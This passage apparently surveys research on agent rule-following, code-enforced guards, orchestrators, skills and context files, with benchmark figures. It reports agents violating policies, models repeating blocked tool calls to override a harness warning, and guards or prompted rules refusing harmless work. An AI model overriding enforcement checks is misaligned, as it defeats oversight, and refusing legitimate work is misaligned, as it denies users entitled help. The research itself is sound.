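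Rules in text do worse when the agent cannot see the fact that determines whether an action breaks them. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, built a test of this called PhantomPolicy. In one case, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The reference sheet is a planning document that HR has put there temporarily. It contains guidance on pay, and only HR staff and managers may see it. Nothing in the file's name or location reveals this restriction, and the agent shares all three files.

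Wu and Gong ran 60 risky cases on each of five models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI. The agents broke a rule in 286 of the 300 runs. When the system prompt stated the organisation's general rules, the number fell to 122. GPT-5.4 nano still broke them in 51 of its 60 cases, compared with 15 to 19 for each of the other four models.

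Surprisingly, the rules helped even though the agents still could not tell which files or people the rules applied to. Wu and Gong counted a risky case as avoided if the agent declined, hedged or otherwise did not carry out the forbidden action, so the rules may have helped by making the agents more cautious. The original prompt had told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, leaving them room to be more careful. The study also included 60 safe cases, but it counted rule violations in them and not refusals, so an agent that turned down legitimate requests would not have scored worse. Stronger wording would not solve the onboarding case, because an agent that always tries to keep HR documents within HR can still send one to an engineer if the document looks like a staff list.

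*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 200 real security incidents at a financial institution. The models proposed responses by choosing from five actions, and two of these, isolating a computer from the network and restoring it to service, required approval. A plan broke the rules if it included either one with no approval on record. Each model planned every incident twice, once with the rules written in the prompt and once without them.

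With the rules stated in text, the share of plans that broke them fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three reruns gave similar overall results, so random variation in sampling does not explain these changes.

The rule about restoring computers may have drawn the model's attention to restoring them, which is what most of the violations proposed, but the study did not test this explanation. The answer format may also have contributed, because the models had to return a list of actions and could not write "restore the computer once the manager approves". An analyst would have reviewed every plan before anyone acted on it, so some of the violations were in effect suggestions that still needed approval. That makes the 87% less alarming, but it doesn't explain why the same text moved the two models in opposite directions. Testing the text only on GPT-5.2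 would not have revealed the increase in violations on the other model.

### From a proposed call to a block or a warning

Enforcement in code starts after the model has generated a tool call and before the harness runs it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, describe the process for rules about the order and content of an agent's calls:

1. The model proposes a call.
2. The harness adds it to a copy of the record of calls so far.
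3. The harness checks the extended record against every rule that it can decide at that point.
4. If the call breaks no rule, the harness runs it.
5. If the call breaks a rule, the response depends on how severe the author has made the rule. The harness can log the violation and run the call anyway, block the call and send the model a message, or end the run.

The block-and-warn setting is a software warning. The harness lets a blocked call through if the model's next call uses the same tool with identical arguments. A stricter setting, soft-block, does not allow overrides and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

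Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that required up to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. The models rarely repeated a blocked call. They did so after 4.08% of warnings about arguments, 1.08% about the order of calls, 0.50% about the number of calls and 0.16% about taking the wrong branch. These rates exclude cases where a model changed one argument and tried again, though it received another warning if the new call also broke a rule. Gemma-4-26B, one of the weakest models, triggered about 96,000 of the roughly 135,000 warnings, so the rates mostly describe that model.

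The compliance score in this study is the share of rules that a run satisfied, with more weight on rules about the order and number of calls. Warnings raised this score for five of the seven models. Accuracy, the share of runs with the right final answer, followed a different pattern.

| Model | Compliance without and with warnings | Accuracy without and with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 50.8% → 91.1% |
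| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 → 0.867 | 55.6% → 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 → 0.717 | 32.5% → 30.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 → 0.891 | 82.8% → 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94.4% → 71.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 → 0.829 | 43.3% → 40.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 → 0.896 | 98.9% → 84.2% |

Average accuracy rose by about 2 points, but only because two models improved greatly. The other five got worse, including the two that had been most accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had usually found the right answer while making its calls in the wrong order. With the warnings, it followed the correct order more often but gave fewer right answers. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the order itself matters, as it does when a clinic has to check for drug interactions before it recommends a treatment, but the rule did harm if only the answer matters.

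A check can also use facts that the agent never sees, as the onboarding case requires. Wu and Gong built Sentinel, a system with access to the organisation's records of people, documents and permissions. Suppose an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and proposes emailing a summary of both to an outside contact. Reading either document was harmless, but Sentinel has tracked both. It adds the flow of information that the email would create to a temporary copy of the records, detects that internal data would reach an outsider, and blocks the call. If a rule calls for confirmation or the records are incomplete, Sentinel requests clarification instead.

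Sentinel correctly classified 93.0% of about 600 recorded runs, compared with 68.8% for a simple filter that searched the visible text for sums of money and words such as "salary". Sentinel missed 37 violations and raised 5 false alarms, even though it had complete records and rules written for this test. Real companies seldom have complete records, and software can't treat the Team Reference Sheet as an HR document until someone has marked it as one.

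Barbieri and colleagues used a program that repairs a plan instead of rejecting it. The program adds missing mandatory actions, inserts steps that have to come first, and removes actions that lack approval. It removed 466 unapproved actions and nearly eliminated violations. The other two repairs were never used because the incidents did not trigger those rules.

Barbieri and colleagues also report that the repaired plans covered as many of the human analysts' actions as before. The 466 removed actions were 431 restorations and 35 isolations, exactly the numbers that appeared only in the models' plans. Since the analysts had not taken these actions, removing them could not have reduced the overlap. The result shows that the program reliably applies its rules, which is valuable, but it does not show that the removed actions were useless.

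### Why not enforce everything?

Some rules are too vague to turn into code. Baracaldo's examples include hateful speech and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and remedies such as adjusting a model's internal activations while it runs work only some of the time.

Other rules are precise, but the harness cannot determine in time whether the agent will break them. For example, a rule may require every search to eventually lead to a citation. An agent that has searched without citing anything has not yet broken the rule, because it could still cite the source in its next call. The harness can block a call only if no possible continuation would satisfy the rule. It can enforce "Never call the delete tool" because a single call breaks that rule, whatever the agent does next. Elkoussy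 and Perez therefore check the citation rule after the run has ended. A hook at completion could send the agent back to add the citation, but it could not undo an email that the agent had already sent without one.

Guards also block legitimate work. The trained guard of Shang and colleagues blocked at least one call in 7.5% of harmless episodes. Putting the rules in the prompt did not avoid the problem, since Claude Sonnet 5 refused 8.8% of harmless requests with that setup. Among other guards, Phi-4 blocked 28.4% of harmless episodes and let through 15.0% of attacks, while PolicyGuard-4B blocked only 2.8% of harmless episodes but let through 32.5% of attacks.

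False alarms add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless calls, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* at 7% and 15 calls, this comes to about 66%, so a guard that seems tolerable on single calls can make an agent useless for a long job. Shang and colleagues found a similar rate when they tested their guard on recorded runs by teams of agents, which averaged about 15 calls. The guard blocked at least one call in two thirds of the compliant runs, although there were only 18 of them.

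If the harness stops an agent after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other, the money is in neither account. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a procedure can leave a system in this kind of inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to reverse the earlier steps or call a person. In their tests, soft-block gave the lowest accuracy of the three settings for five of the seven models, partly because it ended runs that the agent might have recovered from.

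An emergency-room doctor may need the chart of a patient assigned to someone else, and the patient could die if a strict access rule blocked the doctor from seeing it. Hospitals therefore use what Baracaldo calls "break-the-glass" policies, which permit violations of the normal rule under very specific circumstances. An agent's harness could similarly let a person approve a blocked call. The rule's author would then have to decide in advance who may approve what, and someone would have to be available to answer.

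### Whole procedures and external control

Rigid control can also lower the quality of work in which no single action is dangerous. An orchestrator is an external program that guides a model through a procedure. It tracks progress through the conversation and gives the model only the instructions for the current step. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared a popular orchestrator, LangGraph, with putting the whole procedure in the system prompt.

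Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The procedures were flowcharts with 14 steps for booking travel, 14 for troubleshooting the video-call software Zoom and 55 for handling insurance claims. A Claude model played the customer. The researchers collected 200 conversations for each version of each task, and a Claude model graded them without being told which version had produced them.

| Task | Failures with the whole procedure in the prompt | Failures with the orchestrator |
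|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

According to Dennis and colleagues, the orchestrator did worse because the model saw only one step at a time and lost track of the conversation. The code fixed the possible routes through the flowchart, but the orchestrator still used an extra model call at each fork to choose the next step, and some of these choices were wrong. In the insurance task, a wrong choice early on led to the wrong questions and then the wrong decision about coverage.

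The scores may be unreliable because they are a model's ratings of simulated conversations. The table counts a conversation as a failure if the grader rated its task success 3 or less out of 5. When GPT-4.1 graded the conversations again, the full prompt was significantly better in 11 of 15 comparisons and the orchestrator in none. But the full prompt's large advantage in sounding natural almost disappeared, which suggests that the Claude grader favored free-flowing Claude text. In travel booking, the gap in task success shrank from about 0.35 points to 0.20.

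The simulated customers also caused problems. In the paper's example of a failed booking, the customer wants a trip to Spain for four people and says that €2,600 "total" seems tight. The agent agrees, and the customer then objects that the budget was €2,600 per person. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for losing this information, but in the published excerpt the customer had not given it earlier. The grader scored the conversation 2 out of 5 for task success.

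Despite these doubts, the result points in the same direction as Schabert and Peters's findings, which came from different models and a different design. In their study, the larger models also lost some accuracy when they were shown only one step, and only the smallest model gained. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help weaker models, tasks that combine several models, and agents that work with external systems. Their own agents only held conversations and could not move money or delete files. The comparison is therefore evidence about how to guide a capable model through a conversation, and it gives no reason to remove a transfer limit from the code.

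## When procedural guidance improves results

Guidance raises an agent's pass rate mainly when it includes steps the agent would not have taken unprompted. Hand-picked skills for specialised jobs have raised pass rates by more than 60 points on some tasks. Context files for code repositories have barely changed pass rates, although agents mostly followed the instructions in those files.

### Pass rates with and without skills

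Li and colleagues found that skills raised the average pass rate on the 87 tasks of SkillsBench by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations of model and harness improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The table shows seven of them. OpenHands is an open-source harness.

| Model and harness | Baseline | With skills | Rise in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
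| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

A rise in points is hard to compare between agents that start at different levels, because an agent that already passes half the tasks has less left to gain. The normalised gain corrects for this. With both pass rates in per cent:

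normalised gain = (pass rate with skills − baseline) ÷ (100 − baseline)

For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, this is

(67.3 − 51.5) ÷ (100 − 51.5) = 15.8 ÷ 48.5 = 32.6%

The skills closed about a third of the gap between this agent's baseline and a perfect score. MiniMax M2.7 rose by one point more, but its normalised gain is only 20.5% because it had failed far more attempts at baseline. Normalised gain makes small changes near the top of the scale look large, so it is best read alongside the rise in points. For example, a rise from 96% to 98% is a normalised gain of 50%.

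How much skills help depends on the harness as well as the model. Skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, though its baseline was almost the same in both. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how each harness presents skills and runs the agent's tools.

The conditions favoured skills. The researchers asked contributors for tasks that are much easier with skills, and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They chose skills that averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their own quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills in general. A person had also matched each task with suitable skills, so the agent did not have to search a large collection. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this kind of access an upper bound on what skills contribute in use. Their benchmark will also test agents that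 have to choose from an installed library, but so far they have published only the design.

Some newer models score in the same range. On 19 November 2026, the testing company Vals AI ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first on SkillsBench with skills, at 69.8%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6%. A score with skills does not by itself show how much the skills helped.

### Methods the agents did not find

The gains differed widely between fields.

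| Field | Rise in points | Baseline | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
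| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the ranking to training data, which contains much more code and mathematics than material on how specialists process laboratory signals. Natural science had a higher baseline than software engineering and still gained more than twice as much, while finance had the lowest baseline and gained less than the average, so room for improvement does not explain the ranking. With so few tasks in each field, though, one or two unusual tasks could change the order.

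One of the tasks with the largest gains was to find river stations at risk of flooding in data from the US Geological Survey. Without skills, agents set simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of attempts. The skill specified the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the Survey's standard for flood frequency, and gave the function calls to apply it. The pass rate rose to 68.5%.

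In another task, agents had to analyse hedge funds' holdings from their filings with the US financial regulator. Without skills, no agent passed, because they either failed to find the right filings or misread their tables. With a skill that described where the filings are, how they are laid out and how to compare quarters, the pass rate again reached 68.5%. Agents often load data correctly and then fail on a single technical step. On a task that required Excel pivot tables, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 40.7% when a skill showed how to create them from code.

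Much of the average gain comes from a few such tasks. The ten tasks with the largest gains rose by 67 points on average and account for almost half of the total improvement across all 87. The other 77 rose by about 10 points each.

Li and colleagues found that the skills behind those ten tasks contained working scripts with sensible defaults, the names of the right data sources, and warnings about quirks in the data. Some skills also stated the exact file format or mathematical property that the automatic checker tests for. This is legitimate knowledge about a class of tasks, which a specialist would also have. But part of the gain came from telling the agent what the checker expected, which helps less in a job where nobody checks the format.

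### How much guidance to give

Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Length followed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by the total length of their skill files:

| Length of the skill text | Tasks | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
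| Exhaustive | 5 | 0.7 |

The table does not show that shortening a long skill would make it work better, because each row contains different tasks. Perhaps people write exhaustive skills for jobs that are hard to explain, and those jobs would have gained little from a short skill too. The last row also has only five tasks. The experiment's listed settings include a limit of 8,000 tokens on the running context, after which the software dropped the oldest turns. If that limit applied in every harness, a very long skill would have left little room for the work.

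A fairer test gives agents the same knowledge in different forms on the same tasks. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) did this on 30 SkillsBench tasks, with two models and five attempts per condition. Having a skill in any form added 26.7 to 36.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 18.0 to 26.0 for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Dividing the material more or less finely made only a small, uncertain difference, which varied by model. The study is good evidence that these skills helped, but much weaker evidence for any particular length or layout.

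### Skills that agents wrote in advance

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could write its own useful skills, using two sessions. In the first, an agent read the task, looked around the working environment, and wrote one or more skills, but was told not to solve the task. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

| Model and harness | Baseline | Self-written skills | Hand-picked skills |
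|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills left the agents 8.1 to 11.5 points below baseline. Some of the damage came from wrong advice. One task was to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The agent's skill presented it as a critical warning that the coordinates were in millimetres, and its script converted them accordingly. Both of the later runs that Li and colleagues audited used the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The hand-picked skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The file itself was evidently ambiguous, because the researchers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too.)

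In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared one working environment, and writing the skills sometimes used up effort that the task needed. On a file-conversion task, the first session produced and checked a correct file but saved it only in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session delivered anything.

However, bad content cannot explain the whole deficit. In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the skills. Unopened skills should leave the pass rate near baseline, but it was 11 points lower, so part of the drop remains unexplained. The experiment is stronger evidence against this way of producing skills than against all guidance a model might write for itself.

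### The tasks that got worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the hand-picked skills. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer passes in 54 attempts (three for each of the 18 combinations). Chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The explanations therefore depend on pairs of runs, with and without skills, that Li and colleagues compared step by step, finding three patterns.

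Some skills led the agent to use a more complex method than the task needed. On an adaptive cruise control task, where the score fell by 5.6 points, the skill recommended a more rigorous optimisation procedure, and the agent worked through it instead of taking a simpler route to a valid answer. The researchers suggest that skill writers mark optional steps and include a shorter procedure.

Other skills replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen by itself. Scores fell by 7.4 points on an exam-scheduling task and by 1.9 points on a task that involved translating Python code into Scala. A general recipe replaced direct coding and debugging, which these models already did well. Such a skill should state which cases it is for, as well as its preferred procedure.

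The remaining pattern involves tools the agent could not repair. In a task built on the network-monitoring program Suricata, where performance also fell by 7.4 points, the skill committed the agent to a fragile framework. When part of the framework broke, the agent had more to debug, and the run could end before it produced a correct result. The skill needed a fallback and a way to check intermediate results.

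In all three patterns, the skill contained one correct procedure but no guidance on when to use something simpler. The procedures were sound in principle, and a specialist with plenty of time might well prefer them.

### Context files that agents obeyed

Context files gave a very different result. Gloaguen and colleagues built 138 new tasks from repositories with developer-written context files, and the pass rates on those tasks were as follows.

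| Model | No file | File the agent generated | File the developers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. On SWE-bench Lite, the study's 300 tasks from popular Python projects, generated files lowered it by half a point. None of these changes was statistically significant. The p-value for the developers' files was 0.21, so if the files had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, with a p-value of 0.038.

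Each agent attempted each task only once per condition. The 2.4-point rise was not significant (p = 0.21), but a modest benefit is still possible because the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The results do rule out an average gain as large as the one in SkillsBench.

The context files did affect what the agents did. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Part of this gap reflects differences between projects, since a project whose file mentions uv presumably relies on it. But on the same tasks, agents also used such tools more often with a context file than without one. They also ran more tests and searched and read more files.

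Because of this extra work, generated files raised the cost of running the models by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. With GPT-5.2 on the new tasks, the agent followed the testing instructions in the generated files, but the extra tests made almost no difference to the outcome. Removing the testing section cut the cost per task from about 47 cents to 37, while the pass rate fell only from 68.1% to 66.7%, well within random variation.

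Compliance and benefit therefore need separate measurements. Tool-call logs show whether an agent followed the context file, for example by using uv, while pass rates show how often tasks succeeded. If a context file fails to raise the pass rate, stronger wording makes sense only if the log shows that the agent ignored the file. In this study, agents generally followed the files, so stricter compliance would probably have added cost with little other effect.

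Whether a context file helps also depends on what counts as success. A team may want every agent to use uv because its developers do, even if the tests would pass either way. A file that gets agents to use uv is useful to that team, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping context files for requirements of this kind.

### A replication with two newer agents

Other evidence on context files is mixed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compares claims about software architecture in these files with the actual code. It cites one study in which AGENTS.md files shortened running times and others that found higher costs with little or no gain in success.

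In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Khatri repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The tasks were real changes to three Python projects. Claude was given 15 tasks and Codex 17, with three attempts at each. The agent had no context file in the first condition. In the second, the harness put the full text of AGENTS.md into the prompt, and in the third, the agent could consult a set of reference pages whenever it chose.

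| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

For Claude, the difference between the rows is a single pass in 45 attempts. The study is too small to reveal much about modest effects. In Khatri's simulations, a true effect of 30 points would have reached significance only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues had 138 new tasks, but ran each only once per condition.

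The choice of tasks can also hide the effect of guidance, because guidance makes no visible difference on a task that an agent always passes or always fails. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for exactly one of them, so a set of tasks that suits one agent may not reveal an effect on another.

Khatri also examined runs that failed by only one to four tests, where a missing fact seemed most likely to matter. In one, the software was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a request failed. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Neither agent lacked a fact about the project that AGENTS.md could have supplied. On the two near-misses that depended most on project conventions, the real file never turned a consistent failure into a pass. Claude passed one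 of them in two of three attempts without the file and in one of three with it, but that is far too few attempts to show that the file did harm.

In one project, the context file improved the way Claude worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler for a specialised programming language, warns that the full test suite takes more than twenty minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.67 times with the reference pages. The average attempt shortened from about 45 minutes to 34. Claude passed no more tasks, and with only five tasks the saving might be due to chance. But the warning could plausibly help, because an agent cannot tell from the source code how long the tests take and would otherwise have to spend twenty minutes running them to find out.

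### Why skills and context files gave different results

The SkillsBench skills often contained knowledge that the agents had failed to find or apply, while repository overviews mostly repeated what agents could find on their own. This would explain why the skills added 16.6 points and the overviews almost nothing.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested the second half of this explanation. Eight of their 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. To see whether overviews helped agents find the right code sooner, the researchers counted the steps before an agent first touched a file that the real fix had changed. Overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, because it spent steps searching for context files and rereading them even though their text was already in its context.

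The researchers then deleted the rest of the documentation from the repositories and tested three of the agents again. This time the generated files improved results by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The generated text was no longer redundant because it was the only documentation available. The gain was still small, perhaps because the agents could still read the code.

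However, the two groups of studies differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of missing knowledge. SkillsBench kept tasks on which skills helped, while the tasks in the context-file studies came from ordinary changes to software. Models also need less help with software engineering, and most SkillsBench tasks are in other fields.

Studies of public skills for programming remove some of these differences, and their results look more like those for context files. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 50 projects containing 1,000 tasks. The skills suited the projects, but they lowered the share of tasks that agents passed within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2% across four models. They helped in only 17% to 36% of skill-project pairings. For some models, an irrelevant text of equal length caused most of the same drop, while for others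 the skill's content caused it.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with public skills for software engineering. Only a few skills helped, by up to 17.7 points, and these supplied procedures the agent would otherwise have left out. The worst skills lowered scores by up to 17.0 points. The skill format alone does not improve results, so packaging a repository overview as a SKILL.md file would be unlikely to make it useful.

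### Missing knowledge or steadier work?

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., August 2026) casts doubt on the explanation so far, which treats a good skill as a source of knowledge. The researchers collected successful and failed runs of the same tasks, then gave agents cleaned-up records of those runs, a skill that a model had distilled from the same records, or no guidance. They tested GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI.

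In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with records and 59.1% with neither. Skills outperformed records by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4). Both came from the same runs, so the form of the guidance must have mattered. Records preserve failed attempts and detours, and agents that received them ran out of time more often. Skills outperformed no guidance by only 2.8 points (interval −2.3 to 8.0), so this comparison does not establish that skills helped, though it includes skills distilled entirely from failed runs.

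A language model then compared the runs and labelled what each skill contributed. In 65.7% of cases, the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps, a sequence of tools or a checklist. Jiang and colleagues call this procedural anchoring. The skill supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases.

One example concerns a slow online shop. Its checkout had to respond within 800 milliseconds while fetching a user, a configuration and the user's profile from outside services. The profile request needed the user's details first.

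- Without guidance, the agent's checkout answered in 7 milliseconds, so fast that the test concluded it might be bypassing the outside services.
- With the records, the agent fetched the user and the configuration at the same time, waited for both, and only then requested the profile. This took 915 milliseconds.
- The skill advised starting each dependent request as soon as the data it needs arrives. The agent requested the profile the moment it had the user, without waiting for the configuration. The checkout took about 712 milliseconds and passed.

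GPT-5.3-Codex surely knew how to make requests in parallel. The skill got it to arrange them in the right order in this case.

This is weak evidence against the idea that skills supply missing knowledge, because the study could hardly have found much missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had sometimes passed and sometimes failed without help, so the agent evidently knew enough to succeed at least some of the time. The skills also came from earlier runs, so they contained little that an agent had not already worked out. SkillsBench, by contrast, had tasks that no agent ever passed without skills, and its skills came from people. A judge also has to choose one label for the flood skill's statistical method, which is both a fact and a step in a procedure.

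The two studies together suggest that guidance helps when it supplies a method the agent would never have found, or makes the agent reliably use one it finds only some of the time. A repository overview usually does neither. Jiang and colleagues found that skills reduced failures in setting up the working environment from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but reduced mistakes in the algorithm itself only from 8.3% to 7.4%. Those mistakes resemble the failures Khatri found in near-misses, where the agent had the facts and still wrote the wrong code.

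The study also helps to explain why self-written skills failed in SkillsBench. In both studies a model wrote the skills, but this study's model had records of real attempts to work from. The next table compares skills distilled from five successful runs with those distilled from five failed ones. The two Terminal-Bench sets consist of command-line tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | No guidance | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
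|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.5% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

In all six rows, skills from successful runs beat the baseline and skills from failed runs fell below it. A user would probably see smaller gains than those in the middle column, because the agents applied each skill to the task it came from, and a skill may preserve parts of that task's solution. Giving Gemini a short plan drawn from the task's instructions did not produce a similar gain on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, where the pass rate was 47.7%, slightly below the baseline.

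*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) also found a benefit from self-written guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than those in SkillsBench, wrote itself a context to improve its accuracy on data-analysis tasks. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on tasks it had not seen while writing, so the gain cannot come from stored solutions to those tasks. In another setting, accuracy dropped modestly, possibly because the agent relied too heavily on the context.

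A model that distils its past work also needs information about which attempts succeeded. Jiang and colleagues gave the skill writer three successful and two failed runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with or without labels marking which had succeeded. Gemini passed 74.6% of attempts using the skills written with labels and 40.0% using those written without them, which was ten points below its baseline with no skill.

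## Irrelevant guidance and the choice of what to load

In SkillsBench, a person had already matched each task with suitable skills. An agent with hundreds of installed skills has to find the right one itself, and most of the others are useless for the task. In large collections, the usual failure is that the agent never opens the skill it needs.

### Sharing a topic is not enough

Guidance is relevant to a task if following it would help the agent complete that task; sharing a topic is not enough. Suppose a user asks the bookkeeping agent, which has the `supplier-invoices` skill, to invoice a customer. The skill and the request share most of their vocabulary, but the skill does not apply because it is for the purchase ledger and the new invoice belongs in the sales ledger.

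Skills that closely resemble the right one make the choice harder. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) paired skills with similarly described competitors, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. With the total number of skills fixed, models chose the right skill less often when more of the skills had such a competitor. When no skill applies, *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent full marks for selection if it opens none.

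A skill meant for another task can still help. Jiang and colleagues found that related skills sometimes gave the agent a usable procedure, and that choosing the intended skill did not guarantee success.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Research on this kind of distraction began with much simpler tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The extra sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, which does not change the answer of 24.

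OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 variants with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every tested variant of only 6% of the original problems. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. The researchers had selected problems that at least one of their prompting methods solved, so part of the overall drop might have occurred with any change of wording. That would not explain why on-topic sentences lowered accuracy more. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%.

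Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. They represented each problem as a network of quantities, marked the path to the answer, and attached irrelevant quantities elsewhere. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct. On problems that needed five steps, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Scores fell less steeply on shorter problems. Final answers were correct more often than the full set of steps, so these scores overstate how often a user would have received a wrong answer.

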